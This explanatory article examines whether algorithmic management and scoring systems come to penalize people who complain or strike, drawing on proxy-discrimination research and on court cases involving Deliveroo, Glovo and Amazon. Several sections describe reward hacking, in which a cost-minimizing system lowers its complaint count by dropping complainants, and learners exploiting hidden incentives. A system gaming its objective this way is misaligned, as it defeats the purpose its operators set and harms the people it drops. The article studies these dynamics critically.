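# Could AI systems that manage people learn to penalize those who complain?

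## How a system could come to penalize complaining

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do some or all of a manager's work, such as drawing up schedules, timing tasks and scoring workers. Retailers use related software to score customers, social platforms use it to moderate users, and welfare agencies use it to select benefit recipients for checks. The people affected sometimes object. The question is whether such a system can come to treat them worse for objecting, even though nobody designed it to.

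Contesting means objecting to a decision or to one's treatment, whether by complaint, appeal, dispute, request to correct a record, refund claim or strike. A complainant is anyone who contests, rightly or wrongly. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) calls the ability to contest significant decisions an important way to protect dignity and autonomy, and lists familiar ways organizations defeat it: giving no notice of a decision, explaining it badly, or leaving out how to appeal. A penalty for contesting is harder to spot, because the appeal procedure can work perfectly while the people who use it drop in a ranking they never see.

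Complaints cost a firm money because staff have to read them, some end in refunds or back pay, and a few end in court. If a firm builds software to lower its costs, the software will respond to whatever in the data correlates with cost, and complaining often does. The result can be called learned retaliation, meaning worse treatment of complainants that a system learns from its data or its objective (the quantity someone built or trained it to raise or lower), without anyone ordering it. Unlike retaliation in the ordinary sense, it involves no motive.

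US firms commonly use software to help punish workers. The best figures come from *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) of mid-level managers at 6,047 firms in six countries in the summer of 2024. Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, reports that 67% of the US firms used software to sanction poor performance, compared with 4% in the four European countries (France, Germany, Italy and Spain) and 1% in Japan. Across all six countries, the OECD found that 14% of firms used software this way and 23% used it to reward good performance. Many of the tools are not AI. Of the managers who used such tools, 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% said people could not follow the software's logic. These figures show how many firms have the means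 to penalize complainants through software, but they are not evidence that any firm does so.

### Four routes to a penalty

The simplest route is deliberate. Someone decides that complainants should lose shifts or rank and writes that into the software, or uses the software as cover for a decision made elsewhere. *When 'Bossware' Manages Workers* (Tung, Sonn and colleagues, 2025), a report for a US worker-advocacy group, warns that opaque algorithms can mask retaliation by managers. It adds that the volume of performance data makes it hard for workers fired for organizing to prove the real reason. Where software logs every pause and late scan, almost everyone has a lapse on file, and a manager who wants a pretext can find one.

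A blind rule is a fixed rule that counts an event against a person regardless of why it happened. The standard example is the delivery company Deliveroo's former ranking of its riders, in which a missed session counted the same whether the rider had overslept or was on strike.

A system can come to penalize complaining through a fitted correlation, without any rule about absences or complaints. A computer adjusts the weights in a statistical model until the model reproduces past outcomes, such as which workers managers kept. If workers who complained fared worse in those records, any feature correlated with complaining can get a negative weight.

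A system that learns its policy by trial and reward tries different ways of treating workers, receives a score such as cost per order, and shifts toward the treatments that improve the score. If treating complainants worse improves the score, the system can learn to do so even if past managers treated them fairly.

Strictly, only the fitted correlation and the learned policy count as learned retaliation. A blind rule also harms complainants without intent, but a person wrote it, and another person can read it and see the problem, which is seldom possible with fitted weights.

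### How a score finds complainants without a complaint field

An obvious precaution is to keep complaints out of the data. It doesn't work, and a small calculation shows why.

In a hypothetical firm with 1,000 workers, 100 contest their pay. Of those 100, 70 often open the earnings page in the work app, as do 90 of the other 900 workers. About 44% of the frequent openers (70 of 160) are therefore complainants, compared with about 4% of the workers who seldom open the page (30 of 840).

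Now suppose the firm deletes every record of who complained and trains a model to predict what each worker costs it, including staff time spent on disputes. Frequent openers still cost more on average, so the model marks them down. This penalizes 70% of complainants and 10% of everyone else, or 90 people who never complained. Someone who reviewed the penalized workers' files would find that most had never complained, and might well conclude that complaining had nothing to do with the penalty.

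One habit identifies complainants only roughly, but software usually has data on many habits. Suppose half of the complainants and a tenth of the others also visit the help pages a lot, and that within each group the two habits are independent. Then 35 complainants and 9 others do both, so a worker who does both has a 35/44, or about 80%, chance of being a complainant. Even if the firm deleted the earnings-page data as well, other traces would remain.

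Page-opening here is a proxy, a feature that stands in for another because the two are correlated. Proxy discrimination is unequal treatment of a group through a proxy for membership when membership itself is not an input. The idea comes from work on race and sex. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), one of the founding papers, argued that dealing with discrimination by data mining would take more than stamping out prejudice. Researchers call deleting the sensitive field "fairness through unawareness". *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) explains that this fails because of redundant encoding, which means that other features, alone or together, already hold the deleted information. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) makes the same point again and proposes a consistent test for which inputs are proxies.

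*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017), the founding technical paper, counts a quantity inside a program as a proxy only if it is strongly associated with a protected group and also causally influences the output. Its examples concern a bank that decides on home loans. If the bank lends only in zip codes where mostly white people live, it uses zip code as a proxy for race. If it lends in a mix of zip codes that has no association with race, it does not, even though it could have inferred race from the same data. In another example, the bank lends by race-linked zip code but also makes offers to people with little interest in a loan. Its approval figures then show no association with race, although it still uses the proxy. Outcome figures alone can therefore mislead anyone trying to detect learned retaliation from outside.

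Datta and colleagues' method finds proxies, but a person has to decide whether using each one is wrong. That judgment is needed at least as much for complaining as for race. A retailer that lowers the scores of customers with a long record of false claims is doing something different from one that lowers the scores of everyone who asks for a refund, although both scores may use the same features.

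The legal literature adds a narrower test. According to *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), "proxy discrimination" once referred in the United States to intentional discrimination, in which someone chose a proxy because of whom it would affect. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) argues that intent is unnecessary and that the test is why the neutral-looking feature is useful. In its example, a life insurer's model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to testing for certain cancer-linked gene variants. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to carry the variants. If the model included genetic risk itself, membership would no longer predict claims, so the insurer is discriminating by proxy on genetics. It is probably not discriminating by proxy on race,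 even if black applicants end up paying more, because membership would still predict claims in a model that controlled for race.

The same test applies to the earnings page. If page-opening predicts cost only because complainants open the page, its weight should drop to zero in a model that also includes who complained. If frequent openers are costly for some other reason (say, they are new and need more help), the weight should remain, and the harm to complainants is a side effect. Complainants are worse off in both cases, but the system is penalizing complaining only in the first.

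Prince and Schwarcz write that unintentional proxy discrimination by AI is "virtually inevitable" when the law bars the use of a predictive trait and no permitted data captures the same information more directly. If the obvious proxies are removed, the software will find less intuitive ones. Whether this applies to complaining depends on how well complaining predicts the system's objective. If the objective includes the cost of handling disputes, a tendency to dispute things is close to the best possible predictor, and the claim applies. If the objective is on-time delivery, traffic and distance probably predict most of the outcome, and complaining adds little. The choice of objective may therefore matter more than the choice of inputs.

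*Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) shows that whether a model trained on biased records repeats the bias depends on what it predicts. The bias carries over if the model learns to predict the human decision itself, or if the analysts record a zero as the outcome for everyone the humans rejected. With other targets, the bias can reverse. If managers resented complainants and kept only the outstanding ones, complainants would look outstanding in a data set of retained workers, and a model trained on that data to predict job performance would score them higher. A history of hostility to complainants therefore does not guarantee that a model will learn to penalize them, and a model could also learn to do so without such a history.

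Complaining also differs from race or genetics in that people can stop doing it. Prince and Schwarcz say that proxy discrimination undermines the goals of anti-discrimination law, one of which is to keep people from being deterred from socially valuable behavior. Workers who suspect that disputes lower their rank may not dispute the next pay error. If they guess that the app records what they look at, they may also stop checking their pay.

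### Whether complaining pays depends on what the system may do

So far the system has only scored people. The score alone doesn't determine how the system treats a likely complainant. Being expected to complain can even help a person, as when a loud customer gets a free upgrade.

Suppose a complaint costs a firm 10 units, and good treatment, which prevents the complaint, costs 4. One person has a 60% chance of complaining if treated badly, and another has a 10% chance. Treating them badly then costs the firm an average of 6 units for the first person and 1 for the second. A system that minimizes cost treats the first person well, because 4 is less than 6, and the second badly, because 1 is less than 4. Now suppose the system can also drop a person, by ending the contract or sending no more work, at a cost of 3.

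| Treatment | Expected cost, likely complainant (60%) | Expected cost, unlikely complainant (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Treat badly | 6 | 1 |
| Treat well | 4 | 4 |
| Drop | 3 | 3 |

Dropping the likely complainant is now the cheapest choice, even though the person, the objective and the accuracy of the prediction haven't changed. Dropping someone always costs less than treating them well, so nobody gets good treatment any more, and the cutoff for being dropped is a 30% chance of complaining. If the cost of dropping someone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the firm expects to pay a legal penalty, the likely complainant gets good treatment again.

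The frequent openers of the earnings page, who have a 44% chance of being complainants, fall on the side of this line where the system drops people. If 44% is also their chance of complaining about bad treatment, the expected cost of treating one of them badly is about 4.4. A cost-minimizing system would treat all 160 well, including the 90 who never complained, if it couldn't drop people, but would drop all 160 if it could. The score alone doesn't show whether a proxy for complaining will help or hurt the people it picks out.

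Whether dropping people who complain is a malfunction depends on what the objective was for. Reward hacking means scoring well on the measured objective in a way that defeats its purpose. If a firm tracks complaints because it wants better service, a system that lowers the count by getting rid of the people who complain is reward hacking. If the firm only wanted lower costs, the system has done what the firm asked. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) connects reward hacking to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

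In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They call a measured objective $\tilde{R}$ unhackable with respect to the true objective $R$ if no change of policy that raises the expected total of $\tilde{R}$ ever lowers the expected total of $R$. When the system can choose any policy, including ones that randomize, the measure is unhackable only if $R$ or $\tilde{R}$ is constant, meaning that it ranks no policy above any other. So a count of complaints, or any other measure a firm would use, leaves some way to improve the number while doing worse on the true objective. The theorem does not imply that a given system will find that way.

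*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when systems learn this kind of behavior. Its starting example is a recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks, which can raise its score by predicting better or by driving away users who are hard to predict. The paper calls an incentive present if the behavior would raise the score, revealed if the learner would pick up the behavior given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner actually does it. The table above shows only that the incentive to drop likely complainants is present. A system that scores each day separately, with no credit for a quieter help desk next month, might never act on it.

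To test this, Krueger and colleagues built a toy task in which a learner predicts two random numbers centered on zero. The intended answer is zero for both, but predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable in the next round, and so easier to predict. With ordinary training, learners did not take this shortcut. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners now often took the shortcut, even though the measure of performance was the same. In a simulated news recommender, the outer loop also produced faster and larger drift in users' interests. The researchers had built the possibility of such drift into the simulation, so the result shows which training methods exploit it but doesn't estimate how often real platforms do.

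The outer loop can also be a human process. A firm that tries several versions of a ranking model and keeps the one with the lowest support costs is doing something very similar, even if no version is objectionable on its own. Experiments on language models trained on user approval have begun to address whether trained systems actually penalize dissatisfied people in this way.

### Why the error does not correct itself

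The next round of training doesn't correct mistakes of this sort, because the 90 frequent openers who never complained are no longer there. If they had stayed, they would have continued not to complain, and the new data would have shown that the score had misjudged them.

In a feedback loop, a system's decisions shape the data it uses for later decisions. When the firm drops its 160 frequent openers, it learns nothing more about them. The complaint rate among those who remain falls from 100 in 1,000 to 30 in 840, which looks like better service on a manager's dashboard. Suppose the firm then repairs the payroll software that caused the disputes. Frequent openers would now cost no more than anyone else, but the firm would have none left whose records could show this, and it would drop new ones too.

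*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) named this difficulty. Its main example is bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would have returned for trial only if the judge released that defendant. The cases with known outcomes are therefore not a random sample, and anyone comparing an algorithm with the judges has to account for the missing outcomes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem wherever earlier decisions screen people in or out. AI systems still face it. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) notes that the data available for judging a new system come from the decision process the system is meant to improve.

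Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that a model retrained only on the people it accepts can drift all the way to the edge of its range. In their proof, every applicant for a loan would repay. Nine in ten have the feature $x=-1$ and one in ten has $x=1$. The lender scores applicants by $\theta x$, where $\theta$ lies between 0 and some maximum $B$, and accepts anyone with a score of at least zero. With data on everybody, the best-fitting choice is $\theta=0$, and everyone gets a loan. But if $\theta$ starts anywhere above zero, the lender accepts only the people with $x=1$. They all repay, and retraining pushes $\theta$ up to $B$. The lender keeps turning away 90% of applicants, all of whom would have repaid, and each round of data seems to confirm the policy. The authors propose assuming a bad case for the people whose outcomes are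 missing, within limits set by what the lender knows about them, which keeps the model within a bounded distance of the right one.

The loop can run without a formal rejection, since people who get poor service also leave on their own. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) simulated two groups of equal size that a model at first served equally well. Users quit in proportion to the errors they suffered. Chance left one group slightly smaller, retraining then favored the larger group, and after 500 rounds almost nobody from the smaller group remained. Complainants are plausible candidates for the shrinking group because they already have a grievance, though the simulation did not model complaints.

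A tiny difference can start a runaway feedback loop. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police force that sends an officer to one of two areas each day. The more crime recorded in an area so far, the more likely the officer is to be sent there. If a visit turns up crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other, the model ends up sending the officer to the second area every time. Sending the officer out at random would have shown that the two areas are nearly alike. A firm could do the equivalent by keeping a random share of the people it would otherwise drop because of their scores.

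Ensign and colleagues also added crimes reported by residents, which enter the records no matter where officers are. These reports weakened the runaway feedback but didn't eliminate it. People whom a firm has marked down can supply similar outside information by appealing. But a system that has learned to mark people down for contesting decisions would lower their scores again for the appeal.

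## Deliveroo's rider ranking and the right to strike

Until November 2020 Deliveroo, a British food delivery company, ranked its riders in Italy and let those with the best records book their work first. On 31 December 2020 a labor judge in Bologna ruled that the ranking was discriminatory because it made no allowance for strikes or other legitimate reasons for missing a session. The published order, Tribunale di Bologna (2021), describes the ranking in detail, and the company's witness and web pages confirmed most of that description.

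### How riders booked their work

Every Monday Deliveroo opened a calendar of work sessions for the following week. Riders chose their hours and a delivery zone, and each booking left fewer sessions for everyone else. The app let the top 15% of riders book from 11 a.m., the next 25% from 3 p.m. and the remaining 60% from 5 p.m.

A rider's rank depended on a reliability index and a peak participation index. The reliability index fell each time a rider booked a session and failed to log in within its first 15 minutes. A rider who logged in after 20 minutes could still deliver, but the session counted as missed. The app accepted a login only from inside the booked zone. The peak participation index rose with the number of times a rider was available between 8 and 10 p.m. from Friday to Sunday, the busiest hours for home delivery. Both indices covered the last 14 days for which the rider had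 booked sessions.

Cancelling at least 24 hours ahead carried no penalty. The two sides disagreed about later cancellations. Deliveroo told the court that riders could cancel up to the start without affecting their statistics, but it warned on its website that a day cancelled at shorter notice would count among the 14 and might lower those statistics. The company's witness, Martino Madelli, conceded that a late cancellation could occasionally hurt a rider's peak participation. The judge accepted that it could do at least that much harm.

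Antonio Prisco, a rider who had been in all three groups, testified for the unions and gave the best evidence of how much the ranking mattered.

| Calendar opens on Monday | Riders admitted | Weekly hours Prisco said he could book |
|---|---|---|
| 11 a.m. | Top 15% | Up to 40 |
| 3 p.m. | Next 25% | 13 to 17 |
| 5 p.m. | Remaining 60% | 1 or 2, sometimes none |

These estimates come from one man, who was a union activist. Madelli gave no hours, but he agreed that riders admitted at 11 a.m. had more sessions to choose from. According to NIdiL CGIL's *Controvento* (2026), a legal handbook from one of the unions that sued, Prisco had spent months recording waiting times, scores and penalties in a notebook and collecting screenshots from other riders.

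Press reports and legal commentary usually call this ranking "Frank." Deliveroo told the court that Frank was a different program, which had nothing to do with bookings and assigned orders to riders already logged in. The court's order doesn't contradict this.

### A week with a strike in it

Deliveroo never disclosed its formula, so the example below assumes that reliability was simply the share of booked sessions that a rider attended.

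A hypothetical rider in the 3 p.m. group works five days a week, with three one-hour sessions a day. He attended 36 of his 42 sessions in the last 14 days, or 86%. The unions call a strike for a Saturday when he has booked 7 to 10 p.m.

He could cancel by 7 p.m. on Friday and keep his record intact, but then Deliveroo could give the sessions to someone else, and the strike would achieve little. He could also ride to the zone, log in on time and refuse every order. That would protect his reliability too, but he would have to turn up at work to strike. If he stayed at home, he would miss three sessions, two of them in peak hours.

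Saturday now replaces an older day in the 14-day record. If the striker had attended every session on that older day, his attendance falls to 33 out of 42 sessions, or 79%. Prisco testified that a fall from 86% to 81%, after he cancelled weekend sessions late, had moved him from the 3 p.m. group to the 5 p.m. group. The striker would probably drop too, and when he opened the calendar on Monday, he would find one or two hours for the coming week instead of 15.

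His scores recover slowly. When he worked five days a week, a bad day left the record in just under three weeks. But the record only covers days with bookings, and he may now have only one of those a week. At that rate the strike stays on his record for 14 weeks, although he could recover sooner if older missed sessions drop out first. If he finds nothing to book in a week, his reliability doesn't change. To raise his peak index he needs weekend evenings, which riders admitted earlier may already have taken. The low score therefore keeps him from the work that would raise it, and this feedback loop occurs without the system learning anything.

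How far a striker falls in the ranking also depends on how many others strike, because each group is a fixed share of all riders. If everyone with a Saturday booking stays at home, they all lose points and roughly keep their places relative to one another, but if only a few do, the rest overtake them. Riders therefore lose the most places by joining a small strike, which is how most strikes have to start.

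Silvia Simoncini, an official of one of the unions, testified that riders had been reluctant to strike whenever the union suggested it. They told her that if they went on strike, they would lose future work as well as the day's pay.

### The Bologna order

In December 2019, Deliveroo was sued by three unions from CGIL, a large Italian union confederation, representing workers in transport, in shops and services, and in non-standard jobs. Italy's anti-discrimination law already covered self-employed delivery riders, so the judge, Chiara Zompì, did not need to decide whether riders were employees. The law protects "personal beliefs," and Italy's highest court had recently held that these include union activity.

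The unions alleged indirect discrimination, which occurs when a rule that looks neutral can put a protected group at a particular disadvantage, even if the employer didn't intend it. Once the claimants produce facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to show that the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

Zompì found that the ranking treated different situations the same. A rider who skipped a session for a trivial reason lost as much as one who was on strike, ill or looking after a sick child. Deliveroo argued that its software, which the unions called blind, had no information about why riders were absent. Zompì held that the ranking was discriminatory precisely because it didn't take those reasons into account.

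Zompì's strongest evidence came from the company's own witness, Madelli. He testified that Deliveroo considered the reason for an absence in two cases, when an accident kept a rider from finishing consecutive shifts and when the site crashed. Staff then used a program that recorded the missed session as attended, or removed its effect on the rider's figures. Internal procedures allowed no other exceptions. Because Deliveroo already corrected scores in these cases, Zompì concluded that it had deliberately chosen not to do the same for strikes and illness.

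That finding concerns the design of the rule and does not establish that Deliveroo wanted to punish strikers. The unions had hinted at this motive by alleging that the company introduced the ranking just as riders began to strike in 2017 and 2018. The judge made no finding about the timing and held that the discrimination was indirect.

Deliveroo also argued that booking was optional, since riders could log in without a reservation. But they could do so only if a session was still open, and Prisco said he had never found one. The company added that penalizing missed sessions helped other riders, who could have used them. Zompì answered that encouraging early cancellation was fine, but that this did not explain why riders could not be excused for missing a session for a legally protected reason. She wrote that the company had offered assertions about self-employment but no evidence on the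 aim of the rule.

She awarded the unions €50,000 and told Deliveroo to publish the order on its website and in its questions page for riders, with an extract in a national newspaper. Deliveroo had ended the ranking's effect on bookings on 2 November 2020, while the case was still running, so there was no ongoing practice to stop. The company had asked her to close the case for that reason, but she refused because Deliveroo still denied that the ranking had been discriminatory and the unions still wanted damages.

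Deliveroo's public reply was mainly that it had withdrawn the system. Its Italian manager, Matteo Sarzana, said he disagreed with the decision and that it concerned a booking system "no longer in use," according to Wray, in *Italian Union Hails Court Victory over ‘Discriminatory’ Deliveroo Algorithm*. A spokesperson told Vice, for *Court Rules Deliveroo Used ‘Discriminatory’ Algorithm*, that the company did not use the model in Italy or anywhere else.

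It is unclear whether a higher court reviewed the order. NIdiL CGIL lists a December 2023 appeal judgment from Bologna as upholding it, but WageIndicator's *December 2023* (2023) describes that month's appeal ruling against Deliveroo as being about forcing riders to accept a disputed union contract.

### What a potential effect proves

The order names no rider who lost work because of a strike. Deliveroo objected that the unions had not shown that they had riders among their members. Zompì replied that the law lets unions sue over collective discrimination precisely when nobody can readily identify the victims, and that they did not have to describe specific cases. Carlo De Marchis, one of the unions' lawyers, told Wray that the verdict was more disruptive without a particular rider because it applied to all riders. In *Behind the Scenes of Deliveroo’s Algorithm*, Purificato writes more cautiously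 that the court declared the system "potentially discriminatory."

The finding is solid but limited. A striker who stayed at home lost reliability under the rules, and Deliveroo admitted the relevant rule, so no data on actual strikers is needed to show this. The order doesn't establish how often the loss moved riders into a later group or how many hours of work they lost as a result. A rider with a perfect record might have missed three sessions and stayed in the same group. Measuring the harm would have required comparing strikers' bookings before and after a strike with those of similar riders who worked through it. Deliveroo had the records to do this, but the order mentions no such comparison.

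The lack of a known victim is also weaker evidence for the company than it looks. If Simoncini's account is right, the ranking discouraged riders from striking, so few strikers would have losses to show. Her evidence is secondhand and comes from a party to the case, but it fits the incentives the ranking gave riders.

None of this is evidence that a system learned to penalize strikers. The ranking was a rule that took no account of why riders missed sessions. As both sides described it, it counted missed sessions and peak hours, and a rider would have lost the same points for a strike on the ranking's first day as on its last, whatever had happened in between. Clifford Chance's *The Italian courts lead the way on explainable AI* (2021) interprets the order to mean that Deliveroo could have trained Frank not to discriminate, but the order doesn't mention training. Staff made the two exceptions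 by correcting individual records.

Deliveroo could have fixed its rule by adding strikes to the list of excused absences, as long as riders had some way to report that they were on strike. The same fix might fail with a fitted model, which could still penalize strikers through other data that correlates with striking.

### Glovo's excellence score

Courts and regulators have since examined a similar score at Foodinho, the Italian company that runs the delivery service Glovo. In June 2021 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Foodinho €2.6 million and told it to check that its booking and assignment algorithms did not discriminate, according to Wikilabour's *Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Ordinanza ingiunzione 10 giugno 2021* (2021). GRC World Forums reports that Foodinho also had no procedure for riders to contest an algorithm's decisions, such as excluding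 them from work.

The fullest ruling on strikes is Tribunale di Palermo (2023), decided on 17 November. Foodinho gave each courier an "excellence score" based on customer reviews, deliveries over the last 28 days, work at dinnertime on weekends and holidays, and no-shows for booked slots. Couriers with higher scores could book slots earlier. The Palermo branches of the same three CGIL unions sued, again without naming a courier who had been harmed.

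Foodinho argued that a court could not rule on hypothetical discrimination. The judge, Fabio Montalto, held that a real and concrete potential for harm was enough. The company also said that slots seldom filled up, so booking early made little difference. Montalto answered that the disadvantage counted even if it was rare. He pointed out that Foodinho had defended the no-show penalty as protection for couriers who wanted the slot, which makes sense only if slots are sometimes scarce.

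On strikes, the company said that no-shows made up just 5% of the score and that couriers could avoid the penalty by checking in and then refusing orders. The judge compared this to going to the workplace and declining to work. He said that this and staying away were both lawful ways to strike, and that the company could not dictate which one couriers used. He declared the no-show criterion discriminatory because Foodinho had put strikers at a disadvantage by deliberately ignoring the reasons for absence.

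The 5% figure probably understates how much a strike would lower a courier's score. Another part of the score counted deliveries, so a courier who checked in and refused every order would lose points there too, and one who went on strike on a Saturday evening would also lose credit for working high-demand hours. Montalto found both of those criteria discriminatory on other grounds, because they disadvantaged people with disabilities, older couriers and those with family duties. The criterion for high-demand hours also disadvantaged observant Jews who do not work on the Sabbath. He awarded the unions €40,000 and ordered Foodinho to consult them and then draw up a plan to remove the discriminatory effects. As in Bologna, the case established how the rules could penalize strikers, but their actual effect on strikers was not measured.

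The Garante acted against Foodinho again in November 2024, fining it €5 million and telling it to prevent discriminatory uses of ratings based on customer feedback, according to Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024). NIdiL CGIL's summary of the decision says riders still had no way to contest automated evaluations and deactivations. QuotidianoPiù (2024) reports that the score covered 28 days, not necessarily consecutive, and gave more weight to recent work. If only days worked counted, a courier with few slots would have faced the same slow recovery as the striker at Deliveroo.

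The unions have also tried to find out how the score works. In June 2023 another Palermo judge ordered Foodinho to tell them which data and parameters its systems used, including the weight of each and how they interacted. Foodinho challenged the order and lost on 15 December 2025. According to NIdiL CGIL, the court found that the company had still not disclosed how much each parameter counted, how the parameters combined or whether some overrode others. The court held that general descriptions were not enough, though it did not require the mathematical formula. Without the weights, couriers cannot work out how a strike will affect their score, and the unions cannot tell whether the score penalizes strikers in ways the published criteria don't show.

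## Amazon's automated personnel systems and workers who object

Amazon, the second-largest employer in the United States, uses software to time its warehouse workers, count their absences and send them warnings. Workers and unions accuse the company of using that software against people who object. Most of the accusations are that managers punished people deliberately or that rules ignored the reasons for absences. No public evidence shows that an Amazon system learned to penalize complainants, but a model could learn to do so from decisions in the company's personnel records.

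### The Arizona lawsuit

On 13 July 2026 an Arizona man sued Amazon in federal court, claiming it had used its hiring software to retaliate against him. The dates below come from his complaint, as reported in Human Resources Director's *Arizona man says Amazon's hiring system became a retaliation tool* (2026).

| Date | What he alleges |
|---|---|
| 18 October 2025 | Amazon offers him a seasonal warehouse job from 9 November, subject to a background check |
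| 29 October | He emails Amazon's legal department a notice about legal filings that he considers protected |
| 3 November | Human resources acknowledges the notice |
| 4 November, 2:39 a.m. | Amazon manually resets his background check |
| 7 November | He files an inquiry with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination. Amazon withdraws his shift, citing incomplete pre-hire requirements |
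| 8 November | Amazon's system lists him as an active employee |
| 10 November | The background check comes back clean |
| 11 November | Amazon confirms a shift that its system selected for him, and warns that ignoring it may hurt future applications |
| 10 March 2026 | Amazon dismisses him for cause, after its system gave him attendance points |

He says Amazon never let him work the shifts it counted against him. He also claims the company acted on an unfinished background report without first giving him the copy that federal law requires.

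Amazon's outside lawyers told him before he sued that his claims had "no merit," and they declined to offer a settlement. The EEOC dismissed his charge and gave him a right-to-sue notice, which let him go to court but is not a finding in his favor. When Human Resources Director covered the case on 14 July, no judge had ruled on any of it.

The timing is his best evidence, since the reset came less than a day after human resources acknowledged his notice. But the offer had always depended on the background check, and by his own account the check was still unfinished when Amazon withdrew the shift. If an employee did the reset because of the notice, a person retaliated and the software was only the means. If the reset was routine, or was done by an automatic process, he may have run into a fault. It happened at 2:39 a.m., when office staff are less likely to be working.

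A system that adds points for every missed shift will eventually dismiss a worker who can't get in, even if nobody intended it. Such a rule would ignore the reason for his absences, as Deliveroo's did. Even if he proved everything in his complaint, he would not have shown that the system learned anything from his objections.

### Absence counts and automatic warnings

A proposed class action that an Amazon employee, Cayla Lyster, filed in New York in November 2025 provides firmer evidence of a blind rule. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Lyster v. Amazon.com Services, LLC*, Amazon's system deducts from a worker's time-off balance when the worker is away, and emails a warning of discipline or dismissal if the balance falls below zero.

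Lyster, who has a genetic disability, alleges that Amazon put her on unpaid leave while it considered her requests for accommodation, deducted that time from her time-off balance and repeatedly warned her that it might fire her. Besides requesting accommodations, she contested this treatment by complaining to Amazon's ethics office, which found no breach of company policy, and then to the EEOC. The agency found reasonable cause to think that Amazon had violated her rights. It also found that sending termination notices to people waiting for an accommodation discouraged others from asking for one.

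On 2 July 2026 Judge Valerie Caproni let the retaliation claims go ahead for the whole proposed class. She dismissed the class-wide discrimination claims because the absence policy applied to every employee regardless of disability. Under Italian law, by contrast, uniform treatment had counted against Deliveroo. Lyster and Amazon failed to settle in September, and they have until April 2027 to gather evidence.

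Another lawsuit makes similar allegations about Dazaria Parks, a worker with pregnancy-related sciatica. According to Fox Business' *Amazon accused of firing pregnant workers who sought chairs, breaks*, the complaint alleges that automated systems reprimanded her for avoiding packages over 20 pounds and that Amazon automatically fired her on 13 July 2026. Amazon replied that the suit does not reflect the full facts.

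Accounts differ on how much Amazon's system disciplines and fires workers without a manager. In September 2018 a lawyer for Amazon wrote a letter answering a dismissed worker's complaint to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the right to organize. She said the company's system generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors." CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers* reports that in about a year Amazon had fired some 300 full-time workers at its Baltimore warehouse for inefficiency, roughly a tenth of the workforce. When the letter became public, Amazon said it was "absolutely not true" that an automatic system fired people. KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot* reports that the company said its lawyer had made a mistake.

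The lawyer's letter did say that managers asked workers about unexplained gaps in their activity and could stop a warning if they accepted the excuse. Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, also found managers using their judgment within the automated process. Their two years of research on Amazon warehouses, including 16 interviews with workers, showed that it took human intervention to resolve differences between the work people did and the work the system tracked. A manager who resents complaints could therefore correct other workers' records but leave a complainant's alone, so that the file showed only idle time.

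### How managers used the software at Bessemer

The fullest account of deliberate use is *Weaponizing the Workplace*, a study of the 2021 union election at Amazon's warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama. Sociologist Teke Wiggin based it on dozens of interviews with workers and on documents that the NLRB released under freedom-of-information law. Northwestern University's *Teke Wiggin in The American Prospect, The Register, and ASA Podcast* (2025) reports that the study came out in February 2025 and that an Amazon spokesperson responded to its claims in The Register.

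Boguslaw (2025) describes findings that Amazon sent anti-union messages through the devices that directed people's work and through the phone app they needed for overtime offers, shift changes and pay records. Amazon also used the devices to ask questions that workers took as tests of their union sympathies. At meetings where managers argued against the union, staff scanned workers to check their efficiency and disciplinary records. A company program monitored more than 43 Facebook groups, most nominally private, and picked out posts about complaints and planned strikes. Some workers said they had lost their jobs over posts about working conditions.

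During the campaign, Amazon also relaxed its quotas, stopped automatically dismissing people for missing them, and sent human resources managers onto the warehouse floor to answer complaints about an unresponsive automated service. Wiggin calls this leniency "algorithmic slack-cutting." It resembles the earlier cost example, in which a likely complainant is treated well when dropping that person is too expensive. An employer that fires people during a union election risks a federal case, and it can tighten the quotas again afterward. At Bessemer, though, managers chose the treatment, and the software let them apply it quickly to thousands of people.

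The workers voted against the union by 1,798 to 738. Boguslaw takes this as proof that the surveillance and discipline were highly effective, but the vote doesn't prove that, because there was no similar warehouse without these tactics to compare with Bessemer, and workers may have had other reasons to vote no.

In *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing*, Reiber, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for the same kinds of conduct in union campaigns at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University. They collected 142 documents and sorted their findings into the tactics named in the title. "Spacing" means keeping workers apart, for instance by using scheduling software to move union supporters to other stores. "Screaming" means flooding workers with messages, and "scabbing" means using technology to replace strikers, as Amazon did with drivers from its gig-work app.

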